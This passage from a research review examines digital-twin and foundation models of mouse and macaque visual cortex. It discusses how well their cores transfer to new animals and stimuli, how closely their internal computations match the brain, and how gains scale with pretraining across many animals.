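The central experiment tested whether the core had learned something that holds for mice in general. Wang and colleagues froze the weights of the core they had trained on the eight mice, then fitted only the other three modules to each of four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of natural video. For comparison, they trained "individual models", with every module, including the core, fitted to one new mouse alone.

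Models with the frozen core needed less than 30 minutes of video for the median neuron in every mouse to score above 0.65 on new videos, while individual models needed more than 60.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model on five types of stimulus that no part of either model had trained on:

- still photographs;
- drifting Gabor filters, which are soft-edged patches of moving stripes;
- flashing dots with blurred edges;
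- directional pink noise, a blurry random texture that moves in one direction;
- random dot patterns, in which all or half of the dots move together, for example sideways or outwards from the centre.

Models with the frozen core were more accurate on all five. On the drifting Gabor filters, they passed a median score of 0.55 after being fitted to 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, whereas individual models needed more than an hour.

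In this experiment the frozen core is a prior in the strict sense. Many models can fit 16 minutes of a mouse's responses to natural video, and these models predict different responses to moving stripes. The core, trained on recordings from eight other mice, biases the fit towards models that predict those responses well. Neural recordings can therefore give a network a useful bias, at least for predicting the responses of more neurons.

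It is less clear how much of that bias required neural data. The frozen core was trained on more than 900 minutes of video, while each individual core was trained on at most 76. Some of the frozen core's advantage might come from learning the structure of natural video, which a network could also learn by predicting the next frame. A core trained on the same videos without neural recordings would have been a useful control.

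Other work gives some indication of what such a control might find. Task-driven encoding models take their features from a network trained for another purpose, such as classifying photographs, while data-driven models like the twin learn theirs from neural responses. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, found that a data-driven network predicted the responses of monkey V1 neurons better than the best layer of a standard image classifier. Cadena and colleagues had reached a different result, but with different images and with awake rather than anaesthetized monkeys. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* cites a study in which pretraining on other tasks offered little benefit, and notes that the leading mouse models are now data-driven. Features learned from neural responses therefore probably do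 predict neurons better, though the comparisons mostly involve image classifiers, not networks trained on video.

### Does the twin reproduce what physiologists measure?

A twin with a high average score could still be wrong about individual neurons. Physiologists have long described visual neurons by their tuning, such as the edge angle that a neuron responds to most strongly. Wang and colleagues measured tuning in about 30,000 neurons from three new mice. They then showed the same stimuli to the twins, which had been trained only on natural videos, and measured the simulated neurons' tuning in the same way.

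They scored the strength of each neuron's orientation tuning with an index that is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all orientations and 1 if it responds to only one. Among neurons with an index above 0.5 in the twin, the preferred orientations of the real neuron and its simulated counterpart differed by a median of 4 degrees. With the threshold at 0.3, the median difference was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by about 45 degrees. For the neurons most strongly tuned to position, the preferred positions differed by about 2 degrees of the visual field.

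The neurons above the two orientation thresholds made up 11 and 43 percent of the total. For the rest, a preferred orientation means less, because a weakly tuned neuron responds similarly to most orientations. Most neurons also lacked strong spatial tuning in response to the flashing dots used to measure position. The close agreement therefore applies to the strongly tuned neurons, which are the easiest to describe.

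### Predicting anatomy in the MICrONS mouse

The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) produced the largest dense reconstruction so far, a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Before cutting and imaging the tissue, researchers recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons, the cells that make their targets more active, while the mouse watched natural videos. The dataset therefore contains both activity and wiring from one animal.

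The recordings took 14 sessions, which had to follow one another quickly, and each produced only 33 to 53 minutes of training data. Models fitted to single sessions reached median scores between 0.48 and 0.65. With the frozen core, the medians rose to between 0.58 and 0.76.

Wang and colleagues then used each neuron's readout to predict anatomical facts that the model had never been given. The fitted positions matched the known map of the visual field on the surface of the cortex, including its reversal at the border between V1 and neighbouring areas. The 512 weights summarize the features a neuron responds to, and the researchers call them a functional barcode. When two sessions recorded the same neuron, its two barcodes were more similar to each other than to those of different neurons nearby.

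A linear classifier given only a neuron's barcode identified which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy (chance is 25 percent). It also sorted neurons into 11 cell types that anatomists had defined by shape, with 32 percent accuracy (chance is 9 percent). Both figures are balanced accuracies, meaning each class counts equally regardless of how many neurons it contains.

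Depth may confound the cell-type result. The types lie at different depths in the cortex, and two-photon images get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been detecting noise. Wang and colleagues compared a classifier given only a neuron's depth with one given both depth and barcode, and the second fitted the cell types significantly better (p < 10⁻⁹). The barcode must therefore contain some information beyond depth. But the test covered thousands of neurons, enough that even a small improvement can be highly significant, so we can't tell from the p-value how much of the 32 percent remains after accounting for depth.

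Companion studies used the barcodes to predict finer details, though Wang and colleagues report no accuracy or baseline for these predictions. One study examined excitatory neurons near the bottom of layer 4, a middle layer of the cortex. The barcodes predicted which of these cells had unusually restricted dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input.

The twin also predicted which neurons were connected. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses to natural videos are more likely to be connected, both within an area and between areas. Two neurons may respond similarly because they respond to the same feature or because they respond to the same part of the scene. The twin separates these, because its weights describe the feature and its position describes the place.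 In the preprint of their paper, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2023) report that similarity of features predicted which neurons had synapses between them, but similarity of position did not. The barcodes predicted connections even after the researchers accounted for how close the cells' axons and dendrites came to each other.

These results make it unlikely that the twin's features are an arbitrary device for fitting curves. They are weaker evidence that the twin works as the cortex does. Cells of different types and in different areas respond differently, so any accurate description of their responses should help to tell them apart. It would be useful to know how well barcodes based on an ordinary image classifier do at the same predictions. The twin's internal workings need separate study, which Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) began in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*

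### Inception loops

A digital twin also lets researchers search for the stimulus that a neuron responds to most. The number of possible pictures is far too large to search with a live animal, but a model can calculate how its prediction would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The method, which Walker and colleagues described in 2019 under the name "inception loop", uses this to make predictions that the animal can then refute. It works as follows:

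1. Record an animal's neurons while it looks at many natural images.
2. Train an encoding model on the recordings.
3. Pick a neuron, start from an image, and repeatedly adjust the pixels so as to raise the model's prediction for that neuron.
4. Show the finished image to the same animal and record whether the real neuron responds as strongly as predicted.

In one example of the third step, Kindel and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen neuron's predicted firing rate reached a preset level.

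The fourth step is a demanding test because an optimizer will exploit any error in the model that raises the predicted response, much as an adversarial perturbation exploits a classifier's errors. If the model had relied on a feature that merely accompanies the neuron's real trigger in natural images, the optimized image could be full of that feature and fail to activate the neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that several studies have confirmed that optimized images reliably produce strong responses in the visual cortex of mice and macaques.

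There is much less evidence about suppression, because few experiments have tested whether the images that a model predicts will suppress a neuron actually do so. The same paper did a partial test with existing recordings, checking how strongly each neuron had responded to the test images with the highest and lowest predictions. The models identified both extremes for neurons that respond to many images, but for neurons that stay near their resting activity most of the time, they found the strongest response and did poorly at finding the weakest.

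Successful inception loops verify the model's predictions for the best stimuli, but not its mechanism. The loop also requires a living animal, so researchers can't run it on the MICrONS mouse. They have to validate the method in other mice and assume that the result carries over. Wang and colleagues write in their preprint that each new kind of stimulus will need fresh animal experiments to confirm that the core generalizes to it.

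Once a model has passed such checks, researchers can use it for experiments that would be impractical in an animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* studied neurons whose receptive field, the part of the scene that affects them, has two portions, called the fixed and variable subfields. To test how each subfield responds to fine and coarse detail, the researchers took 10,000 random pieces of natural images for each neuron, placed them in one subfield while leaving the other unchanged, and had the model predict the responses. At half a second per image, showing a live mouse the set for one subfield of one neuron would take over 80 minutes.

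### MacaqueITBench: how much accuracy encoding models lose

Results from monkeys are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MacaqueITBench dataset to measure how much accuracy encoding models lose when the test images differ systematically from the training images. Seven macaques viewed 8,233 natural images over 109 sessions, with more than 300,000 presentations in total. Most of the electrodes were in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object vision in primates.

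Madan and colleagues built task-driven encoding models from eight networks that others had trained on large collections of images. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a linear readout from the networks' features to each neuron. They then split the images by simple properties. In one split, they fitted the readouts on the 75 percent of images with the least saturated colours and tested them on the rest. Other splits used hue, contrast, brightness and colour temperature, and held out the low or middle part of the range instead of the top. As a baseline, they also held out a random 25 percent of the images.

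All eight networks predicted responses to the unfamiliar images worse than responses to the random ones. When the test images came from the top of the range, the best result was from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which kept 66 percent of its accuracy on images with high colour temperature. The worst was from a vision Transformer, which kept 20 percent on highly saturated images. Using features from earlier layers of the networks did not solve the problem. Some of the loss could be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the test images vary less, but that is unlikely to explain a fall to 20 percent. These changes are also minor compared with the switch from natural videos to moving stripes.

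Madan and colleagues could partly predict the drop in performance from how unfamiliar the test images were. For each test image, they used the features of a standard image classifier to find the most similar training image, measured the distance between the two as one minus their cosine similarity, and averaged these distances over the test set. Models tended to do worse when the average distance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all the splits by image property. One would expect this of models that interpolate between familiar examples and have no strong inductive bias to guide their predictions further away.

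The mouse and monkey results are hard to compare directly because Madan and colleagues report squared correlations, while Wang and colleagues report unsquared ones. With somewhat over an hour of training video, the individual mouse models scored about 0.65 on new videos and about 0.55 on drifting Gabor filters. Squaring these gives 0.42 and 0.30, so the models kept roughly 70 percent of their accuracy on the Gabor filters, slightly more than the best case in macaques. The estimate is rough, and the two studies also differ in species, brain area and stimuli.

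They also differ in how the features were learned. The twin's core was trained on neural data, whereas in MacaqueITBench only the readouts were. Madan and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that training the networks themselves on neural data might improve generalization. The mouse results are consistent with that suggestion, but confirming it would require testing both kinds of model on the same recordings.

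Collecting more data, which is how computer vision has dealt with unfamiliar images, has limits for neural recordings. Madan and colleagues note that some vision models learn from about a billion images. In their sessions, each image was on screen for 83 milliseconds, followed by a gap at least as long. At that rate, a monkey would have to watch without a break for more than five years to see a billion images. Models of the brain will need good biases of their own to generalize from the recordings that researchers can realistically make.

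### Predicting neurons and performing tasks

The twin was trained only to predict neural responses, so its generalization to stripes and dots doesn't show whether it would recognize objects better than an ordinary network of the same size.

Researchers could find out by freezing the twin's core, training a classifier on its features with one kind of picture, and testing the classifier on another. They would need to compare the twin's core with a core of the same design trained on the same videos without the recordings, and with a shuffled control. This would be fairly easy to try, since Wang and colleagues have released a version of the model and the code for fitting the frozen core to new data.

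In *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026) fitted a model called ACNet to more than 3,000 neurons in ferret auditory cortex, using 42 hours of natural sounds from over 100 categories. A sound's category was easier to decode from the model's later layers, although ACNet had not been trained to categorize sounds. A model can therefore pick up features that are useful for a task just by learning to predict neural responses. Decoding accuracy by itself doesn't show whether those features generalize better than the ones a network would learn from the sounds alone.

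The mice whose recordings trained the twin also watched the stimuli passively, so their responses contain little information about which features they would use to make a choice.

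## Looking inside the trained models: do they compute as the brain does?

A digital twin may predict accurately without computing its answers as a mouse's brain does. To check, researchers can look inside the twin and measure every unit's response to any number of stimuli, which they can't do in an animal.

### Two ways to map neural responses

Bertram and colleagues examined Wang and colleagues' digital twin of mouse visual cortex. They presented it with 88 sequences of moving patterns, including stripes and fields of drifting dots or lines, and measured how units at each stage responded. They then compared these responses with recordings from mouse retina and V1 that Dyballa and colleagues published in 2024.

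Such data can be arranged as a spreadsheet with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, so that each row holds the whole population's response to one stimulus. If every row is plotted as a point, stimuli that evoke similar responses land close together. This plot is the decoding manifold. Since each point has as many coordinates as there are neurons, Bertram and colleagues kept only the few directions along which the points differ most. If each kind of pattern forms its own cluster, someone who saw only the neural activity could tell which kind of pattern was on the screen.

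The encoding manifold plots the columns, so each point is a neuron. Two neurons lie close together if they respond to the same stimuli with the same timing. To capture timing, Bertram and colleagues put a whole time course in each cell of the spreadsheet. They broke the data into a small number of components, each with its own typical stimuli and time course, and positioned each neuron by how much of each component its responses contain. The retina's encoding manifold falls into separate clusters, which correspond to known types of retinal ganglion cell (the cells that carry the eye's output to the brain). V1's is continuous, and response patterns change gradually across it.

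They also plotted the path the population's activity takes while a stimulus is on the screen. In the retina and V1, the paths for similar stimuli form a tube-like bundle, and different stimuli have different bundles. A network could match the brain on one of these plots and fail on the others. For example, it might separate the stimuli as well as V1 does but use units unlike any neuron.

### Stage by stage through the mouse twin

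One might expect the twin's convolutional stage to resemble the retina and the recurrent stage after it to resemble the cortex.

The convolutional stage was unlike a retina. In its first layer, the different patterns were mixed together on the decoding manifold, and the eighth layer separated them only somewhat better. Activity in the eighth layer rose at the start of every stimulus and then hardly changed. Both layers had a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus for as long as it was on the screen. The mouse retina has no such cells. V1 has some unselective neurons, but they are inhibitory and blend in with more selective ones.

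In *Manifolds and Modules*, an earlier version of the study, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) traced the unselective units to padding, the filler values that a convolutional network uses where its filters extend past the edge of the image. This group of units disappeared when they sampled only from the central region. They kept the group in their analysis because the artefact is present whenever the network runs and its effects spread inwards. Part of the twin's internal activity therefore comes from a programming convention rather than from the mice. In the paper's subtitle, *How Function Develops in a Neural Foundation Model*, "develops" refers to changes from one stage of the trained network to the next, not to changes during training.

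The recurrent stage was much closer to the mouse. It separated the patterns best, many of its units preferred a particular direction of motion, and its activity formed tubes. But its tubes were more tangled than the mouse's, and its paths crossed one another less often. Noise in the mouse recordings could have added crossings, but Bertram and colleagues think noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have made the paths erratic from the start, and the crossings came mostly near the end.

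In the readout, the encoding manifold split into separate clusters. Each cluster contained units from a single feature map, which is a set of units that apply the same filter at different positions, and these units responded almost identically. Real cells vary more, even within one type. The final output mixes these features separately for each simulated neuron, and its encoding manifold was smooth, like V1's. However, many of the simulated neurons responded only briefly, unlike the recorded neurons.

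Bertram and colleagues also averaged four standard measures of how similar each stage is to the mouse data. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Stage of the twin | Match to retina | Match to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, layer 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Convolutional, layer 8 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The recurrent stage is the best match in both the plots and the scores, but the scores miss some of what the plots show. None of the four measures detected that the recurrent stage's encoding manifold clearly differs from V1's. One measure, which compares how activity changes over time, even rated the first layer a good match. This is probably because drifting stripes repeat, so they drive that layer's activity in loops, which the measure failed to distinguish from the mouse's tubes.

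Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin" because it predicts the mouse's responses reasonably well but processes the stimuli differently. The retina comparison seems a little harsh, since Wang and colleagues trained the twin only on cortical recordings and nothing in the training required its early layers to resemble a retina. Anyone reusing the core for another task would also discard the readout, which had some of the least brain-like features, and keep the layers up to and including the recurrent stage, which matched V1 best. Even so, a core whose early layers work differently from the mouse's visual system could fail on different images.

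Bertram and colleagues suggest bringing future models closer to the brain by adding recurrent connections to the early layers, like those in the retina, and by giving the readout fewer, more mixed features. Both changes would build in brain-like structure by hand. If they work, the improvement will come partly from engineers' existing knowledge of biology, which training on recordings was supposed to make unnecessary.

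The study covers one twin and a narrow set of stimuli, and its measures of the tubes are new.

### What can be read out of V1 twins

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight twins of mouse V1. All eight learned from the same recordings of three mice running freely in an arena and had the same recurrent stage. They differed only in the visual encoder, the part that processes each frame. Lima and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the stimulus from the model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to use.

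The first probe had to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from about 41 percent for the worst twin to 78 percent for the best. Another probe had to detect a faint patch flashed against a noisy background, and its accuracy rose with contrast. In the motion test, some dots drifted in one of two directions while the rest moved at random. Most twins scored close to the chance level of 50 percent, and even the best averaged only about 56 percent.

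The poor result on motion may not hold for other twins. The twin that Bertram and colleagues examined was trained on far more data, and its recurrent stage had many units that preferred one direction of motion. The models in Lima and colleagues' study were trained on clips of five frames, or about a quarter of a second, so their training may have done little to make them track motion for longer. Success on orientation isn't strong evidence of brain-like computation either, since even random filters respond differently to stripes at different angles.

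Twins that predicted neurons better also tended to do better on the probes. Across the eight architectures, probe performance correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not quite statistically significant. These figures are uncertain because there are only eight data points. We also can't conclude that learning to predict neurons produced the better representations, because an encoder that suits visual data in general might do well on both measures.

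There were also exceptions. Two twins had nearly the same prediction score (0.527 and 0.533), but the orientation probe was right 78 percent of the time on the first and 61 percent on the second. Someone choosing between them by prediction score alone would have picked the second, which had much poorer information about orientation.

Lima and colleagues also measured individual units and found moderate selectivity for orientation and a preference for broad stripes, which is broadly compatible with mouse V1. Their last measurement concerned how a model spreads its activity over different dimensions. They ranked the directions in which the activity varies from largest to smallest and fitted the rule

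λₖ ∝ k^(−α),

where λₖ is the variance along the k-th direction. If α is 2, the hundredth direction has a quarter of the variance of the fiftieth, and if α is 1, it has half. A smaller α therefore means that more directions carry a meaningful share of the activity. The better predictors had flatter spectra of this kind, closer to those reported for mouse V1. This is encouraging for the transfer of priors, because how strongly a network represents each feature affects what it learns next. But it is again a correlation across a handful of architectures.

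### Whether retrained models agree about the same neurons

If a twin's parameters capture what a neuron does, those of a second twin trained from different random starting values should capture the same thing. The natural parameters to compare are each neuron's readout weights, known as its functional barcode, but they can't be compared number by number because each twin's core has its own features. Researchers therefore group the neurons by barcode within each twin and check whether the groups match.

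The usual score is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of neurons belongs together. It is scaled so that identical groupings get 1 and chance agreement gets 0. Turishcheva and colleagues used it in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* (2024). According to the summary of that work in *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025), an older kind of readout, which gives each neuron a full map of the positions it draws on, produced more consistent groups than a newer kind, which gives each neuron a single position. However, the older kind predicted responses less well. Adjusting the penalty on the size of the weights improved consistency, but the scores were still too low to support claiming that the groups are distinct cell types.

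Low scores could mean that the models disagree about the neurons, or that the neurons don't fall into distinct groups. Suppose two models agree exactly on every neuron's preferred orientation, and the preferences are spread evenly over all angles. If clustering places the group boundaries at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees for one model and halfway between those angles for the other, the adjusted Rand index for the two groupings is only about 0.33. V1's continuous encoding manifold suggests that the low scores may arise in a similar way.

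Nellen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by building a preference for groups into the training. They added a penalty that pulls each neuron's weights towards the centre of a cluster, reasoning that if clear types exist, this should make the models better or more consistent. The groups did become more consistent from one run to the next, while predictions stayed about as accurate. The method also worked on recordings from the retina and from primates. But a penalty that pushes neurons into clusters can make the clusters more repeatable whether or not the brain has them, so better consistency alone doesn't show that clear types exist. The preference for groups is an inductive bias in the strict sense, but the researchers supplied it themselves.

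This is compatible with the earlier finding that a neuron's barcodes from two sessions resemble each other. Those barcodes came from the same frozen core, so comparing them tested whether the readout was stable, not whether a newly trained core would yield the same description of the neuron.

### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model can score well even if it has many features that the brain lacks, because the readout can give them a weight of zero. A study led by Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada looked for such features by also using recorded neurons to predict the models' features. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) describes the test, which used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 images in other styles such as drawings. The models predicted the neurons well, but the neurons were much worse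 at predicting many of the models' internal features.

UA.News' *Researchers find a discrepancy between AI and brain mechanisms* reports that the researchers found no such asymmetry when they predicted one brain from another. This makes it less likely that the asymmetry arose only because a small sample of neurons is bad at predicting anything complicated, and more likely that the models have features that primate brains do not use. The study concerned models of primate object recognition, not the mouse twins, so it would be worth repeating on a network whose core was trained on recordings. Ordinary co-training wouldn't necessarily remove the extra features, since its loss does not penalize them directly. Removing them may be useful, because the parts of the models that matched the brain better also predicted human behaviour better.

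### Can prediction lead to explanation?

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they can learn from these models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

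One reason to think the models compute as the brain does is that they work on animals they weren't trained on. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes this to patterns of activity that many neurons produce together. For example, when a monkey compares two successive stimuli, all the neurons in its prefrontal cortex take part in patterns that represent both what the stimulus was and when it came, instead of each being handled by separate neurons. These patterns tend to appear whichever neurons researchers record, and they are similar in different animals doing the same task. A model trained on many recordings can learn them, and its success on a new animal is evidence that it has learned something brains share.

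Serre and Pavlick (2025) reply in *From Prediction to Understanding* that a model can capture a regularity without capturing what produces it. Ptolemy's astronomy accurately predicted the positions of the planets with circles moving on circles, although the planets don't move that way. In their modern example, foundation models trained on simulated orbits predicted the orbits very well but failed on related physics problems. This suggests that the models had not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all the data.

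The same could happen with brain data, since several mechanisms can fit one recording. But networks do sometimes recover the structure behind their data. Serre and Pavlick accept that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models write. They don't think anyone has shown something comparable for models of the brain. The mouse twin's weights partly reflect anatomy but don't reveal how the cortical circuit computes. A model can also predict people's choices well without making decisions as people do. Centaur, which was trained to predict choices in psychology experiments, was in some cases accurate even without the task description, apparently by using patterns in the sequence of earlier choices.

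A network with a huge number of parameters may also have no short description. The essay in The Transmitter contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which can explain why someone spinning on a chair speeds up when he pulls in his arms. It also cites Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicted, which was perfectly accurate but useless.

The best reason to look inside a trained network is that it is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes treating AI models as biologists treat laboratory animals, as systems to perturb and change. Serre and Pavlick likewise think that studying a network's internals can produce useful hypotheses even if the brain works differently. For example, researchers can make a language model turn "good" into "bad" by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and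 the same pattern produces opposites in other contexts. Perhaps relations between concepts correspond to fixed patterns in human brain activity too, which experimenters could test with scanners or electrodes. The comparison with laboratory animals is limited, however, because a fruit fly's shared ancestry with us gives some reason to expect its mechanisms to carry over, whereas only training could make a network resemble a brain.

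Serre and Pavlick doubt that more data alone will close this gap. Larger models predict better, but the brain's mechanisms came from a particular history of evolution and development, and nothing in the training forces a network to arrive at the same ones. They suggest starting from architectures based on biology or training networks under constraints like those of development.

The essay in The Transmitter notes that neural foundation models could help choose which neurons to stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state, even if nobody understands how the models do it. The model's mechanism still matters to an engineer who only wants it to work, because a stimulated brain is outside the range of ordinary recordings. Bertram and colleagues likewise think that digital twins need to resemble the brain closely enough internally to support experiments of this kind.

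The dispute over the body is partly about how much data a model would need. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes brain function so thoroughly that models of the brain should include it. The mouse twin does this only to a small extent, because it receives the animal's state as input but doesn't move anything itself. In principle, a large enough model could learn the body's influence from recordings of brain and behaviour. *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that this will probably be intractable in practice, because a neuron's response also depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps everything the animal has lived through.

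## Pretraining across many brains: what more data buys

Wang and colleagues' digital twin learned its core from eight mice. Brain foundation models are trained on recordings pooled from dozens or hundreds of animals or people. If brains share a prior, a model trained on many of them might learn it and need less data from the next one. Pooling is difficult in practice because no two recordings contain the same neurons.

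### One model for many sets of neurons

An ordinary network takes its inputs in a fixed order, but neuron 12 in one mouse has no counterpart in another. One solution is to give each recording its own adapter, a small matrix that converts the activity of its neurons, however many there are, into a list of numbers of fixed length. All recordings share the rest of the network.

The other solution treats a recording like text. A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which can vary in length. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. For electrode recordings, a token can be a single spike, labelled with its time and the neuron that fired it. For calcium imaging, a token is a short stretch of one neuron's activity.

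The model also has to identify which neuron each token came from, so it learns an embedding for every neuron, a list of numbers that training adjusts to describe how that neuron behaves. It also learns a session embedding, which describes what all the neurons in one recording have in common. For a new animal, researchers fit embeddings for its neurons and either freeze or fine-tune the rest of the network. This is another form of the division between core and readout, with the shared network as the core.

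Training usually needs no labels. Researchers mask part of the recording and have the model predict it from the rest. The choice of what to mask matters a great deal.

### Four ways to hide activity

In an early example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on recordings of 26,376 neurons from 39 mice (*Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*). The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of labs that all run the same experiment. Electrodes recorded from the same five brain regions in every mouse while it performed a decision-making task.

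Earlier models of this kind hid random moments in time. Zhang and colleagues alternated between four kinds of masking:

- hiding the future and predicting it from the past;
- hiding some neurons and predicting them from all the others;
- hiding neurons in one region and predicting them from the rest of that region;
- hiding neurons in one region and predicting them from other regions.

An extra token indicates which kind of masking is in use, so one model can switch between tasks.

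They scored the predictions in bits per spike:

(log₂ P_model − log₂ P_mean) / number of spikes,

where P_model is the probability that the model gives to the recorded activity, and P_mean is the probability under the assumption that each neuron always fires at its average rate. A score of 0 is no better than that assumption, and a negative score is worse. At 1 bit, the model makes the recording twice as likely for every spike in it.

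In a test on a single mouse, a model trained only to fill in the activity of hidden neurons scored 1.04 at that task and −0.21 at predicting future activity. A model trained with all four kinds of masking scored 0.98 and 0.57. Zhang and colleagues then pretrained a model on 34 mice, fine-tuned it on each of five new mice, and compared it with models trained only on the new mouse.

| Task | One mouse | Pretrained on 34 mice |
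|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons, from all others | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| The future, from the past | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Hidden neurons, from the same region | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Hidden neurons, from other regions | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| The mouse's choice (accuracy) | 85% | 88% |
| Whisker movement (R²) | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Pretraining helped most with predicting future neural activity and hardly at all with whisker movement. Accuracy on the mouse's choice stopped improving after 10 mice. The kind of masking often mattered more than the number of animals. When Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 34 mice but hid only random moments in time, it scored 0.79 on hidden neurons, while a model trained on one mouse with all four kinds of masking scored 1.00. The one-mouse model also did better on both tasks involving brain regions, but not on predicting future activity.

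### OmniMouse

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026) is the largest study of this kind in single neurons. Its dataset covers 323 recording sessions in the visual cortex of 73 mice, with 3.1 million neurons and more than 150 billion readings. The neuron count is somewhat inflated because the researchers often imaged the same tissue more than once and counted its neurons each time. The mice saw films, photographs and artificial patterns such as moving stripes and dots.

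Each step of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a session and takes two seconds of activity from 4,096 of its neurons, together with the video, the mouse's running speed and measurements of its pupil.
2. It cuts each neuron's activity into 11 overlapping strips, each a third of a second long, and turns every strip into a token. It then adds the embeddings for the neuron, the session and the animal. This makes about 45,000 tokens.
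3. It chooses one of 119 masks. When the goal is to predict neurons, the target is the last second of activity from 3,072 of them. The masks differ in what the model can use, such as earlier activity, other neurons, the video or the animal's behaviour.
4. The network compresses the visible tokens into a much shorter list, combines it with features of the video and passes everything through a Transformer.
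5. For each hidden strip, the network looks up the neuron's embedding and uses it to predict the activity. The program compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the weights.

The model also has to predict the animal's behaviour when a mask hides it. One network can therefore forecast neural activity, fill in the activity of missing neurons, predict responses to a video and decode what the mouse is doing. The part that processes video started from random weights, so whatever OmniMouse learned about vision came from these recordings.

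### More mice or more parameters

Willeke and colleagues trained versions with about 1 million to 300 million parameters on 8 to 323 sessions. The scores below are correlations with responses to single showings, without correction for noise.

| Task | 8 sessions, 5M parameters | 323 sessions, 5M parameters | 323 sessions, 300M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the past | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
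| Forecast from the past and the video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Predict from 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Predict from 256 other neurons and the video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Decode behaviour | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

On the tasks with video, using 40 times as many sessions raised the score by 0.07 or 0.08, while using 60 times as many parameters raised it by only 0.02. More sessions and more parameters both helped on the other tasks. Increasing the model size beyond 80 million parameters brought almost no improvement, and the 300-million-parameter version was slightly worse at decoding behaviour. More sessions helped at every model size tested. Willeke and colleagues conclude that these models are now limited by data, whereas language models have had so much text that they improved mainly by getting larger.

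These sizes count only the Transformer layers that all neurons share. Every version also has 779 million parameters specific to individual neurons, sessions and animals, which make up most of the "1-million" model.

More data helps, but each further gain requires much more of it. The rise from 0.27 to 0.35 took a little over five doublings, from 8 sessions to 323, or about 0.015 per doubling. At that rate, another 0.08 would take about 13,000 sessions in total. Some of the improvement may also come from training on more recordings from the same animals. Willeke and colleagues tested on new recordings from seven mice that were in every training collection, and three of those mice contributed more sessions as the collections grew.

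Willeke and colleagues also tested pretraining on the SENSORIUM 2023 competition, in which models predict mouse V1 responses to video. They froze the pretrained 80-million version and fitted only the parameters for the competition's neurons and animals. This model scored 0.313, against 0.295 for a 5-million version trained from scratch on the competition's ten mice. However, when they averaged the predictions of five networks of each kind, both scored 0.327. On unfamiliar kinds of stimulus, the averaged networks trained from scratch were slightly ahead, at 0.293 to 0.288. Both kinds beat the original competition winner, so most of the improvement over the winner seems to come from the model's design rather than the hundreds of extra sessions.

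Willeke and colleagues suggest that larger datasets might bring sudden new abilities, as some researchers have reported for language models. So far the curves are smooth, and larger models did not gain more on harder versions of the tasks. It is also unclear how much a model would learn about vision from training on more sessions. One second of past activity predicted the next second about as well as the video did, which means that much of the predictable activity in mouse visual cortex is ongoing and not a response to the video.

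### Where transfer between animals fails

*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) sets up a common test for such models, using a larger International Brain Laboratory dataset that covers 139 mice and 276 brain regions. Each mouse turned a wheel to bring a striped patch to the centre of a screen. Models could pretrain on data from 126 of the mice and were tested on the other 13. Most models could use part of each new session to adapt to its neurons.

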